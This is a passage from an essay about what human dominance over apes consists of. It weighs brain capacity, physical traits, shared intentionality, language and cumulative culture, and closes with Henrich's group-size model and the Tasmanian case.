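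In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities, not from the raw computing power of individual brains. Both accounts could be partly right, since a larger capacity would help people learn from one another. But capacity alone explains little of what humans have done since they acquired it. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that sequences of signs made by hunter-gatherers in Central Europe needed roughly as much information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared more than 30,000 years later.

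## What human dominance consists of, and what humans lack

If people 40,000 years ago had much the same mental capacity as people today, capacity alone cannot explain why humans now have so much more power over other animals than they did then. An explanation has to account for what that power consists of and when humans gained it.

### Power over apes

The best evidence that humans dominate apes, as premise 3 assumes, is that ape numbers rise and fall with human activity. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, largely because of logging, fires and oil-palm plantations, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *멸종 위기 '오랑우탄'…다음은 우리일 수 있다*. About 104,700 remain there, and Sumatra has fewer than 14,000 Sumatran orangutans and fewer than 800 Tapanuli orangutans, compared with more than eight billion humans worldwide. All three orangutan species are critically endangered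 (Mongabay, *Orangutan Day*, 2026), as is the western gorilla (Mongabay, *Ebola, twins and women-led conservation*, 2026).

Mountain gorillas, by contrast, have increased in number since people began protecting them, Rhein-Zeitung's *Studie* (2026) reports. Lab Manager's *Great Ape Assessment Reveals Human Activity Is Greatest Driver of Ape Abundance* describes an Africa-wide assessment in which roads, human population density and GDP predicted ape numbers better than forest cover did. People also capture and sell apes. In the late 2000s, some 150 chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas reportedly went from Guinea to China, according to allAfrica.

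Much of this harm is unintended, since few people who buy palm oil want orangutans to die. But governments could stop the clearing of forests, which orangutans have no power to do. Human power over apes also has limits. In November 2025 a cyclone caused landslides on Sumatra that killed an estimated 58 Tapanuli orangutans, about 7% of the species. The flooding also killed more than 1,000 people, according to Terra Daily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape*.

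### Dominance and biological success

Researchers often illustrate human dominance by comparing the total weight of different kinds of animal. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated how much carbon each group of living things contains. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimated live weight instead, using population counts for 392 species of wild land mammal and a model for the rest. To make the figures comparable, the live weights are divided by six, which gives their approximate carbon content. The table shows both sets in millions of tonnes of carbon.

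| Group | 2018 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 65 |
| Livestock | 100 | 105 |
| Wild land mammals | 3 | 3.7 |
| Wild marine mammals | 4 | 6.5 |

On either estimate, humans and livestock make up about 95% of the total. Domestic dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the live weight of all wild land mammals at 22 million tonnes, but critics who used local population densities estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 wild species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answer that the critics' method gives unreasonably large populations. Even 55 million tonnes would be less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

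Total weight measures biological success, however, and a species can succeed without dominating others. Cattle weigh about 420 million tonnes, more than the 390 million tonnes of all humans, yet people decide when most cattle breed and die. Termites and Antarctic krill each weigh nearly as much as humanity, and bacteria weigh about a thousand times more, but none of them controls what happens to people. If a conservation programme tripled the number of chimpanzees, humans would still have just as much control over what happens to them.

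### When humans became dominant

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, farming began about 12,000 years ago, and industry is about 250 years old. Humans therefore lived entirely by hunting and gathering for 96% of their history. The human population has grown from one billion to eight in barely two centuries, according to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*. In the 1850s, wild mammals still weighed roughly 200 million tonnes, about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025).

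These dates are a problem for premise 3 if rank means inborn intelligence. Human brains were already about their present size when the species appeared, so people 200,000 years ago would have outranked chimpanzees by about as much as people do now. They could probably have killed a chimpanzee, but they could not have decided whether chimpanzees survived as a species. One possible answer is that human minds improved later. The shape of the skull kept changing, and ability can change without leaving a trace in bone.

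Another answer is that humans and their ancestors had considerable power long before farming. Ash and burnt bone in Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa suggest that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) used fire about a million years ago. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* argues that even earlier hominins hunted for meat and did not depend on stealing carcasses from other predators. According to Freedman (2013), in *Researchers Unwind the Evolution of Throwing*, stone-pointed projectiles go back about half a million years, and before that hunters could have thrown rocks and sharpened sticks. Some archaeologists credit only *Homo sapiens* with weapons that work at a distance. Milks, Parker and Pope (2019), in *External ballistics of Pleistocene hand-thrown spears*, tested simpler spears by having trained javelin athletes throw them.

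The disappearance of large animals is better evidence of early power. Around half of the land mammal species that weighed more than 40 kg died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Ritchie (2021) puts the loss at more than 178 species. Bar-On and colleagues say that human activity contributed, though researchers still disagree about how much was due to climate change. Bar-On and colleagues also cite an estimate that the total weight of wild land mammals has fallen sevenfold since then, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the starting figure is very uncertain. Many of these species disappeared before anyone farmed, so if people were a main cause, hunters with stone and wooden weapons could wipe out animals much larger than a chimpanzee.

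Dating human dominance from the extinctions shortens the delay between the modern brain and dominance, but the extinctions still began some 250,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Part of that delay is due to geography, since people could not exterminate Australia's giant marsupials until they reached the continent. Chimpanzees and gorillas survived the hunter-gatherers in Africa, where humans and apes have shared a continent the longest.

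A long delay also doesn't rule out intelligence as the cause. Suppose human power doubled every 10,000 years from the start. After 250,000 of the 300,000 years, it would still have been at only 3% of its present level. Such steady growth would be barely noticeable for most of history and then look like a sudden takeover. Real growth was less steady. The human population has doubled three times in the last two centuries alone. Either way, people today have something that people 200,000 years ago lacked, mostly knowledge that built up over generations. Premise 3 has to include that knowledge to explain why dominance came when it did.

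### Strength, speed and senses

Apart from Ayumu's possible lead in remembering numerals, chimpanzees' clearest advantages over humans are physical, though popular accounts exaggerate them. The Anchorage Daily News (2013), for example, says that chimpanzees are perhaps four times stronger than humans, pound for pound. Tests in the 1920s suggested a figure of three to four times, but *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* recommends scepticism because the methods were poor and nobody replicated the results.

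O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues reviewed the available data in *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution* (2017) and concluded that chimpanzees are on average about 1.5 times as strong as humans for their weight. They then measured single muscle fibres and used the results to model whole muscles on a computer. In the model, a chimpanzee muscle could produce 1.35 times as much force and power in movement as a human muscle of similar size. Individual fibres were about equally strong in the two species, and the difference came partly from chimpanzees having a larger share of fast-twitch fibres, which are powerful but tire quickly. About 67% of a chimpanzee's fibres are fast-twitch, which is about twice the human share, according to UMass Amherst's *Chimpanzee ‘Super Strength’ and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution*.

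An advantage of this size can disappear in a direct contest, since chimpanzees are usually lighter than people. A 50 kg chimpanzee that is 1.5 times as strong for its weight would only equal a 75 kg man. This may explain why a 1943 test, reported in *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*, found no difference in absolute strength. A later pulling test, described in *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes*, found a nearly twofold difference between 42 people and a group of five chimpanzees and six macaques. The people included university basketball players and professional climbers. But *Jocks versus Geeks* cautions that the animals were pulling for food, and that differences in build may have affected each species' leverage.

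Humans are also poor sprinters. Usain Bolt, the fastest on record, reached about 44 km/h, while a cheetah can exceed 90. *Elastic energy storage in the shoulder and the evolution of high-speed throwing* (Roach, Venkadesan and colleagues, 2013) describes hominins as slow and weak compared with other carnivores, and as having no fangs or claws.

Some animals have senses that people lack. Humans cannot hear sounds above about 20 kHz, and many bats hunt with calls well above that. European robins and sea turtles can find their way by the Earth's magnetic field, and nobody has shown that people can. Nobody has found echolocation or a magnetic sense in chimpanzees either, so these senses cannot help explain why humans dominate apes. But people also decide what happens to the places where bats roost and turtles nest, and they gained that power without these abilities.

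The human sense of smell is better than commonly believed. McGann (2017), in *Poor human olfaction is a 19th-century myth*, traces the belief that it is poor to the French anatomist Paul Broca, who had not tested people's sense of smell. Broca had noticed that the olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose, is a small part of the human brain. He thought that large frontal lobes had given people free will and left them less ruled by smells. The bulb makes up about 0.01% of a human brain and 2% of a mouse's. But the human bulb is at least six times larger than the mouse's in absolute terms, and it has a similar number of neurons to other mammals' bulbs.

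Which species has the more sensitive sense of smell depends on the odour. The Weizmann Institute's *Your sense of smell is actually pretty amazing* describes comparisons in which humans were more sensitive than rats to 31 of 41 chemicals and more sensitive than dogs to 5 of 15. A sense of smell, like a mind, has strengths and weaknesses, so ranking species by it requires choosing which odours count. Detecting faint odours is also only one part of using smell, and dogs remain useful for work such as customs inspection.

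### Throwing, endurance and hands

Humans have physical advantages of their own, most strikingly in throwing. A trained adult male chimpanzee can throw a ball at only about 32 km/h, according to Harvard University's *The Evolution of Throwing* (2013). Baseball pitchers aged 12 or 13 routinely reach 97 to 113 km/h, and professionals exceed 145. A professional's ball carries about 20 times as much kinetic energy as the chimpanzee's, because energy rises with the square of speed. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* notes that apes usually throw underarm, over short distances and with poor aim.

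Roach and colleagues recorded the movements of 20 trained throwers to find out how people throw so fast. When a thrower steps forward and turns the torso, the arm lags behind, which stretches the tendons and ligaments of the shoulder. The tendons and ligaments then spring back and whip the arm forward. This stored energy can supply about half of the work of rotating the upper arm. A brace that limited the stretch reduced ball speed by 8%. The brace blocked only part of the stretch, so the experiment does not show how fast a person with a chimpanzee's shoulder could throw. The features of the waist, shoulder and upper arm needed for this kind of throwing first appear together in *Homo erectus*, about two million years ago. Evidence of more intensive hunting dates from around the same time, which fits the idea that throwing evolved for hunting but does not prove it.

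Human legs have mostly slow muscle fibres, which produce less power but tire less easily. Queeno, Reiser and colleagues (2023), in *Human and African ape myosin heavy chain content*, identify this as a change since the human line split from that of chimpanzees. The change made people weaker but helped them to walk and run long distances. Their arms also became free for other work. de Diego, Casado and colleagues (2022), in *Elbow Extensor Muscles in Humans and Chimpanzees*, note that humans use their arms mainly to handle things, while chimpanzees also need theirs for getting around. The human hand has a long thumb that meets the fingertips, so it can grip small objects firmly and precisely.

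A supporter of premise 3 could fairly reply that throwing and endurance matter little now, when loggers clear forests with chainsaws and poachers shoot apes with guns. Humans' lack of strength and speed also helps the premise, since it rules out brute force as the explanation for their dominance. But guns and chainsaws came at the end of a long history of making things by hand. A dolphin has a large brain, but it has flippers and lives under water, so it could not have lit a fire or made a spear, however intelligent it was.

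The human shoulder, which is suited to throwing, may also have contributed to humans' lead over apes in intelligence. Roach and colleagues suggest that throwing made hunting safer and more successful, and that the extra calories from meat allowed *Homo erectus* to grow a larger brain.

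## Shared intentionality and language

Michael Tomasello, who helped design the Primate Cognition Test Battery, thinks the way humans act together separates them from apes more than any individual skill does. Hunting a large animal with spears, for example, usually takes several people, who have to choose a target together and divide the work. Tomasello attributes this way of acting to shared intentionality, the capacity and motive to form joint goals and joint attention with others. He and Moll argue that people are so capable mainly because they can combine the powers of many brains, not because each brain is so powerful.

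### From joint attention to norms

The theory starts with joint attention, which children develop at around the age of one. Two people attend jointly to a thing when both look at it and each knows that the other is looking. This common ground gives meaning to simple gestures. If a stranger in a hardware store points at a bucket, you will probably be puzzled, but when a friend who is helping you look for a bucket does the same, the gesture means "here is one".

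Infants already interpret pointing in light of what they have been doing with the person who points. In a 2009 experiment by Liebal and colleagues, an adult and an 18-month-old tidied up by putting toys in a basket. When the adult pointed at a ring, the infant put it in the basket. If the two had been stacking rings on a post, the infant took the ring to the post. When an adult who had not been tidying up with them came in and pointed at the ring, infants did not put it away.

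The next step is a joint goal in which each partner has a role. The partners want to reach the goal together, understand both roles well enough to swap, and will help if the other gets stuck. Finally, children extend "we" from one partner to their whole group and learn its norms and conventions. Three-year-olds who have learned how to do something will object when another person does it differently. Shared conventions let strangers cooperate, because they can use the same words and follow the same rules. Tomasello and Moll think that governments and other large institutions needed no further genetic change, only larger settlements and time to build on skills that toddlers already have.

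Shared intentionality and language could explain how similar individual minds produce very different societies. Suppose an ape and a person each discover a better way to crack nuts. Other apes may learn something from the ape if they happen to be watching. The person can demonstrate the method, describe it to people who were not there, and agree with others on who gathers and who cracks. The discovery then changes what the whole group can do, and later generations can improve on it.

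### When a partner stops

If two people share a goal and one of them stops, the other should try to bring the first one back. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) used this idea in *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees* to test 32 children, aged 18 or 24 months, and three young chimpanzees raised by people. Each of the four tasks needed two players. In one, a player held up a cylinder while the other took out a toy. In another, the players lifted opposite sides of a small trampoline to make a block bounce. Partway through, the adult partner stopped for 15 seconds.

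Every child tried at least once to get the adult to start again, for example by pointing at the equipment or pushing a handle towards him. On average, 18-month-olds communicated with him in 60% of interruptions and 24-month-olds in 64%. The chimpanzees coordinated well with their partner when they could get food, but they ignored the trampoline. In 22 interruptions, none of them tried to bring their partner back, and they mostly wandered off or tried to get the food alone. After getting a toy out, 30 of the 32 children tried to put it back in, which suggests they enjoyed the cooperation as well as the prize.

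The results for the children are convincing, but three chimpanzees is a very small sample. The same three also took part in a 2005 study of swapping roles, in which none of them offered a partner an object while looking at her face, as some one-year-olds do. Much of the evidence that chimpanzees lack joint goals therefore comes from the same animals. Warneken and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a chimpanzee did recruit his partner. The two had to pull handles at the same time, and he sometimes took her by the arm and led her to the equipment. He may have been using her as a tool, but a child who points at a handle might be using a partner the same way. The trampoline game is better evidence of a joint goal because there was no toy to win, though a child might still have wanted the adult only as a means of having fun.

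### Sharing, helping and hunting

Hamann and colleagues (2011) found that by the age of three, children tend to divide what they have earned together equally, even when one of them could easily keep it all. Chimpanzees cooperate less well when one animal can take the food. *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?* reports that the two species did about equally well when the food was easy to share, but bonobos cooperated better when one animal could monopolize it. Part of the chimpanzees' difficulty may therefore be competition over food rather than an inability to coordinate. Earlier experiments had mostly found no altruism in chimpanzees, but Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) report in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* that they do help others in basic ways.

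Group hunting by wild chimpanzees is a harder challenge to Tomasello's theory. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, Christophe Boesch and colleagues watched groups hunt monkeys in the trees. By their account, a driver chases the monkey in one direction, blockers climb trees to stop it from turning, and an ambusher moves silently ahead to cut it off. The hunters seem to share a goal and take different roles in reaching it. Tomasello and Moll reply that each chimpanzee may simply be chasing the monkey for itself from the best position still free. The monkey would end up surrounded either way, so watching successful hunts cannot easily show which account is right. It would help to know what the others do when one hunter gives up, but researchers cannot make a wild chimpanzee abandon a hunt at a chosen moment.

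### Pointing to inform

One-year-olds point to show an adult where a lost object is, even when they don't want it. In 2010 Tomasello and Moll wrote that no ape had ever been seen to point just to inform someone. Captive apes do point for people, but to ask for things. They also have trouble understanding helpful gestures. When a person points at the cup that hides food, apes often look at the cup and then choose at random. If the person instead tries and fails to reach the cup, chimpanzees choose correctly. They seem to understand that someone wants the cup, but not that someone is trying to help them. Upbringing also matters, since two apes raised in human homes used pointing about as well as children did.

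Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes take account of what a partner knows. Three male bonobos, including Kanzi, watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second person, who would uncover the food if he could find it, sat behind a barrier with or without a window. After the barrier was removed, he waited ten seconds while asking aloud where the food was. Each bonobo had 24 trials with the window and 24 without. The odds that a bonobo would point were about 3.4 times as high when the partner had not seen where the food was hidden, and the bonobos also pointed sooner. Catherine Crockford, who studies communication in wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect.

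Critics have proposed simpler explanations for the bonobos' pointing. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, points out that the bonobos had learned in practice trials that a partner who saw the hiding place would find the food without help. A partner who had not seen it would find the food only a third of the time by guessing, so pointing was more useful with him. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the experiment, but the bonobos had spent years with people beforehand. Royka and Santos suggested that the bonobos wanted the food and did not know whether the partner would get it for them, which would not require understanding that he was ignorant. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out this explanation.

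Even on the most generous interpretation, the bonobos pointed to get food for themselves. Wild chimpanzees come closer to informing others in order to help them. In a 2012 study by Crockford and colleagues, chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a snake when nearby companions had not noticed it. Fear or the companions' behaviour might explain some of that. Apes probably adjust their signals to what others have seen, at least in some situations. Tauzin's own experiments suggest a narrower difference, in that both apes and infants changed how they pointed in tasks they had not practised, but only infants did so to give an ignorant partner more useful information.

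### Symbols, composition and recursion

Language goes well beyond pointing because its words are symbols, whose meanings depend on convention. The word "dog" doesn't sound or look like a dog, and people understand it only because English speakers use it in the same way.

Phrases and sentences also have compositional meaning, which depends on what the words mean and how they are combined. "Mary kisses Bill" and "Bill kisses Mary" describe different events with the same words. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (Klinedinst, 2025) explains how we can tell that people use rules rather than a memorized list. Someone who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" will understand "bad mopper" the first time they hear it, so they cannot have memorized its meaning.

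A rule is recursive if it can apply to its own results. Adding "great" to "grandmother" gives "great grandmother", and adding it again gives "great great grandmother", so two words can form an unlimited number of phrases. Without recursion, a small vocabulary can form only a limited number. Chimpanzees have 12 main types of call, which can form 132 (12 × 11) ordered pairs of different calls, few enough to memorize.

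### Apes that learned human symbols

From the 1960s onwards, several projects tried to teach apes a language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned more than a hundred signs from American Sign Language. Nim Chimpsky, another chimpanzee, learned about as many, but the leader of his project, Herbert Terrace, concluded in 1979 that Nim was not making sentences. Nim's longer strings mostly repeated the same few signs, and he often copied what his teachers had just signed.

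Kanzi did better, especially at understanding speech. In tests published in 1993, he responded correctly to 72% of about 660 spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Many of the requests were too odd for him to have learned one by one. His own utterances were short, such as "Kanzi ball", which named him and something he wanted (Crockford, Wittig and Girard-Buttoz, 2026, *Utterance evolution*). Apes can therefore learn symbols and make some use of word order, but none has learned to build phrases within phrases as children do.

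### Call combinations in wild apes

The language projects tested what apes could learn from people. Two studies in 2025 looked instead for compositional meaning in the calls of wild apes. Linguists call a combination trivial if its meaning is just the sum of its parts. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* gives the example of a "blond dancer", who is both blond and a dancer. "Bad dancer" is nontrivial because "bad" modifies "dancer", and a bad dancer need not be a bad person.

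Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) inferred the meanings of bonobo calls from the situations in which they were made (*Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*). They found four compositional combinations of calls, three of them nontrivial. One was a peep followed by a whistle, which bonobos use at sensitive social moments such as sex or displays of dominance, according to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*.

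Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion*, recorded 4,323 utterances from 53 chimpanzees in the Taï forest and studied 16 two-call combinations. For each call and combination, they calculated how often it occurred with each of 22 kinds of event, such as feeding or travelling. They then measured how differently any two were used by taking the Euclidean distance between these proportions, where 0 means identical use. A grunt followed by a panted grunt was 0.17 from a panted grunt alone, so the first grunt seemed to add nothing. Chimpanzees usually made single hoos while feeding, travelling or resting, and single pants while approaching, playing or being friendly, but they used a hoo followed by a pant mostly when nesting. That combination was 0.53 from the closest single call.

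The nesting call is a good example of a new meaning, but not of a compositional one. It resembles an idiom such as "go ape", which people have to learn as a whole. Klinedinst thinks other combinations might be like this too. Neither study identified a general rule for working out the meanings of different combinations from their parts, like the rule that works for both "bad dancer" and "bad mopper". Where the meanings just add up, the animal may be making two separate calls about the same situation. Klaus Zuberbühler, a former supervisor of two of the bonobo researchers, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language of bonobos has characteristics that were previously thought to be* that the researchers inferred the meanings only from context, so someone still has to test whether bonobos themselves understand the calls that way.

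Some monkeys, which are less closely related to humans than apes are, also combine calls. *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning* reports that female sooty mangabeys often grunt and then twitter while feeding, but twitter and then grunt mainly when being friendly to infants. The 2025 studies show that wild apes combine calls far more than people had thought, and perhaps compositionally. Crockford and colleagues conclude that only humans are known to use rules that freely produce new meanings. Nobody has found phrases nested within phrases in any animal's natural calls. Signals about things distant in time or place also seem rare, although honeybees dance to show where food is and researchers have reported such signals in orangutans.

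### Why only humans have language

Tomasello thinks language grew out of shared intentionality. On this view, a word, like a pointing finger, has meaning only because speaker and listener share common ground and follow the same convention. An animal that does not expect others to inform it would have little reason to learn what their symbols mean.

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky give the central role to a separate computational capacity called Merge. Merge joins two items into a unit that it can then join to something else. "The" and "ape" make "the ape", which combines with "like" to make "like the ape", and so on without limit. They argue that a small change in the brain made Merge possible, and that Merge served thought before people used it to communicate. If they are right, cooperation might explain why people talk, but not why their sentences have this structure.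 A third possibility is that language needs only the greater information capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi propose, and no special capacity of its own.

These explanations can be compatible because they cover different parts of language. Shared intentionality helps explain how a group comes to agree on what a word means, and Merge explains why phrases nest. Neither accounts for both, so language could need the two together. A larger memory would help with long sentences whichever explanation is right. Infants understand pointing by 14 months, before they speak in sentences, which fits Tomasello's theory but does not show that the earlier skill causes the later one.

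Finding intermediate steps in apes could make a sudden origin of Merge less likely. Crockford and colleagues suggest that nesting developed from fixed ordering rules. They cite evidence that some human languages may rely largely on word order, so a group could probably communicate a great deal without much nesting. In chimpanzees, 49 of 58 two-call combinations also occur with a third call added, which looks like a step towards nesting. But nobody has shown that the pair keeps its own meaning inside the longer sequence, as "the ape" does in "I like the ape".

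### Another ability or a multiplier

Shared intentionality and language could each be one more ability in a mind's profile, like working memory, or they could multiply the value of the other abilities. Suppose each of ten individuals has a 5% chance of solving a problem, independently of the rest. If they cannot share the answer, each one's chance of getting it stays at 5%. If anyone who finds it tells the others, that chance rises to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If individual ability doubles, so that each has a 10% chance of solving the problem alone, the chance of getting the answer rises by 5 percentage points without sharing and by 25 with sharing, to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

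A composite score would misrepresent an ability like this because it adds a fixed amount for each point of social skill, whatever the other scores are. In the example, sharing is worth more to individuals who are better at solving problems, and worth nothing to those who never solve any. The example overstates the value of sharing, since real people forget, lie and misunderstand one another. Even so, modest differences in the ability to share could plausibly outweigh large differences in individual problem-solving.

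Tomasello and Moll make the stronger claim that shared intentionality also changes how each person thinks. In one set of studies they describe, infants became familiar with three toys, two that an adult had also handled and one that she had not seen. She then came back and asked excitedly for a toy without saying which. Infants who had explored the first two toys with her gave her the third, but those who had only watched her explore them alone could not tell which toy was new to her. Joint activity therefore seems to help infants learn what other people know. It is less clear that everything distinctive about human thought begins this way. Tomasello and Moll counted understanding false beliefs as uniquely human, but later eye-tracking experiments have made that doubtful.

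Language helps people pool their thinking, and it improves individual thinking more clearly than shared intentionality does. Students playing the card game Concentration made almost twice as many errors when they could not name the pictures to themselves. A person alone would keep the benefit of naming things but would have nobody to share a goal with.

If shared intentionality and language are multipliers, premise 3 needs changing. If two species were equally able as individuals but only one pooled its knowledge, that species would still become far more powerful. Humans and apes do not quite fit this example, because by the age of four children also outperform apes on physical tasks. But that lead would be a poor guide to the difference in power, most of which would come from people using one another's ideas.

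## Cumulative culture and group size

Cumulative culture is the knowledge and technique that build up over generations, beyond what one individual could invent. When ten people share their answers to a problem, each of them gains within one lifetime. If they also pass the answers on to their children, the next generation can start from those answers and add its own discoveries.

Arrow-making in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, is an example of cumulative culture. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that making a bone-tipped arrow took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and that four of the tools had no other use. Learners probably copied earlier arrow-makers accurately enough to keep the steps that worked, since it is unlikely that any one hunter invented the whole process. Teachers could point out details that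 were easy to miss, such as how to straighten gnarled wood. Learners also preferred to copy people whose arrows flew well, so good ideas and lucky accidents spread while bad ideas disappeared. People could develop the process this way without understanding why every step worked.

### Explorers without local knowledge

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes European explorers who died in places where other people lived well. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men eventually died. Inuit had lived in the area for generations and knew how to hunt seals through the ice and make warm clothes and snow houses.

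In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, on their way back from crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people made cakes from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers did the same. But nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers probably left out the steps that make it safe. They ate plenty of it and still wasted away. The Yandruwandha took in the explorers' companion John King, who survived.

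In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a contributor with a physics degree cites the deaths of explorers who lacked local knowledge, and admits to having no idea how to make bronze or stone tools. The deaths show that educated people cannot quickly work out for themselves what local people know. But the explorers were often ill or exhausted, and they had only months to solve problems that local people had worked on for centuries. Their failure is therefore little evidence of what people can achieve by reasoning over a longer time.

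### A three-stage puzzle box

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups could build up a solution together. They gave a puzzle box to 35 Scottish children aged three and four, to chimpanzees in Texas and to capuchin monkeys in Strasbourg. Sliding a door released carrot, pressing a button let the door slide further to release apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still to release grapes. The children got stickers instead, larger and more attractive at each stage. Two individuals could use the box at once while others watched.

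Each group of children had the box for two and a half hours, and 15 of the 35 children reached the third stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees got that far in 30 hours, and none of the capuchins did in 53. In four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to complete all three stages, but her example did not help the others much.

The children told one another what to do ("push that button there"), copied one another, and gave away stickers 215 times. The chimpanzees and capuchins never voluntarily gave away food. The table shows how many children at each stage received each kind of help.

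| Highest stage | Children | Got instruction | Mostly copied others | Got a sticker from another child | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues conclude that the children did better than the animals because they taught and copied one another and shared their rewards. The researchers found no sign that the animals failed because others stole their rewards, dominant animals kept the box to themselves, nobody watched low-ranking solvers, or they were satisfied with carrot.

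The table shows only that help and success went together. AFP's *Is sharing the key to advanced society?* (2012) reports that Robert Kurzban and Clark Barrett suggested something unmeasured might explain both, such as an ability to sense when a companion needs help. A bigger problem is that children reached the third stage without any social support in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, a 2020 follow-up that Dean helped to write. A single child could therefore find the solution, whereas cumulative culture goes beyond what one individual could invent. The chimpanzees may have failed partly because each animal was worse at solving problems.

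The primatologist Victoria Horner also doubts that the experiment rules out cumulative culture in chimpanzees. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, she says chimpanzees can imitate and help one another but take longer to invent something new and need more demonstrations. She also wonders whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy.

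### Henrich's model of group size

Even good learners usually copy a difficult skill imperfectly. Henrich's 2004 model shows how a large group could keep improving anyway. Suppose N people are learning to make arrows, and each tries to copy the best arrow-maker. Most end up worse than the person they copied, but a few end up better through luck or a good idea.

Henrich assumes that the copiers' skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high scores. The curve peaks at α below the best person's skill, so α is how much skill a copier typically loses, and it is large for skills that are hard to learn. The curve's spread is β, which is large when people's attempts differ widely.

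The average of a Gumbel curve is 0.577β above its peak, so the average copier ends up α − 0.577β below the best arrow-maker. But the best arrow-maker was already above the group's average. For N people whose skills follow the same kind of curve, the expected lead is β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The group's average therefore changes by this lead minus the average loss in copying:

change in mean skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

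If α is 7 and β is 1, the average copier loses 6.42 points. The group improves only if its best member is more than 6.42 points above the average, which requires more than about 616 learners (e^6.42). The table gives the change per generation for this skill and for a slightly harder one.

| Number of learners | α = 7 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −2.82 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −0.74 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

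When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, the easier skill improves more slowly and the harder one declines. Over time, the group would lose its most difficult techniques and keep its simpler ones. N is the number of people whose work a learner could copy, so it can include people in neighbouring groups.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia, 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders used only about 24 kinds of tool. Their nearest neighbours on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets. Tasmanians had once made bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so. Fish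 bones also disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, although some archaeologists think the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools got slightly better over the same period, as the model would predict if they were easier to learn to make.

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children and older people, and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives an N of about 800. He suggests that isolation reduced N so much that the islanders could no longer maintain their hardest skills.

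Others have argued that Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because their climate did not require them. Henrich replies that Tierra del Fuego is at least as cold, and its people had sewn clothes, fishing nets, barbed spears, and bows and arrows. They also had more contact with a continent than the Tasmanians did. The Tiwi, who lived on two isolated islands off northern Australia, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools in a comparison of 23 foraging peoples.

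Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The islanders went on making baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder. Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull. He also notes that people probably used some of the lost bone tools to make warm clothing, which was harder than making the tools.

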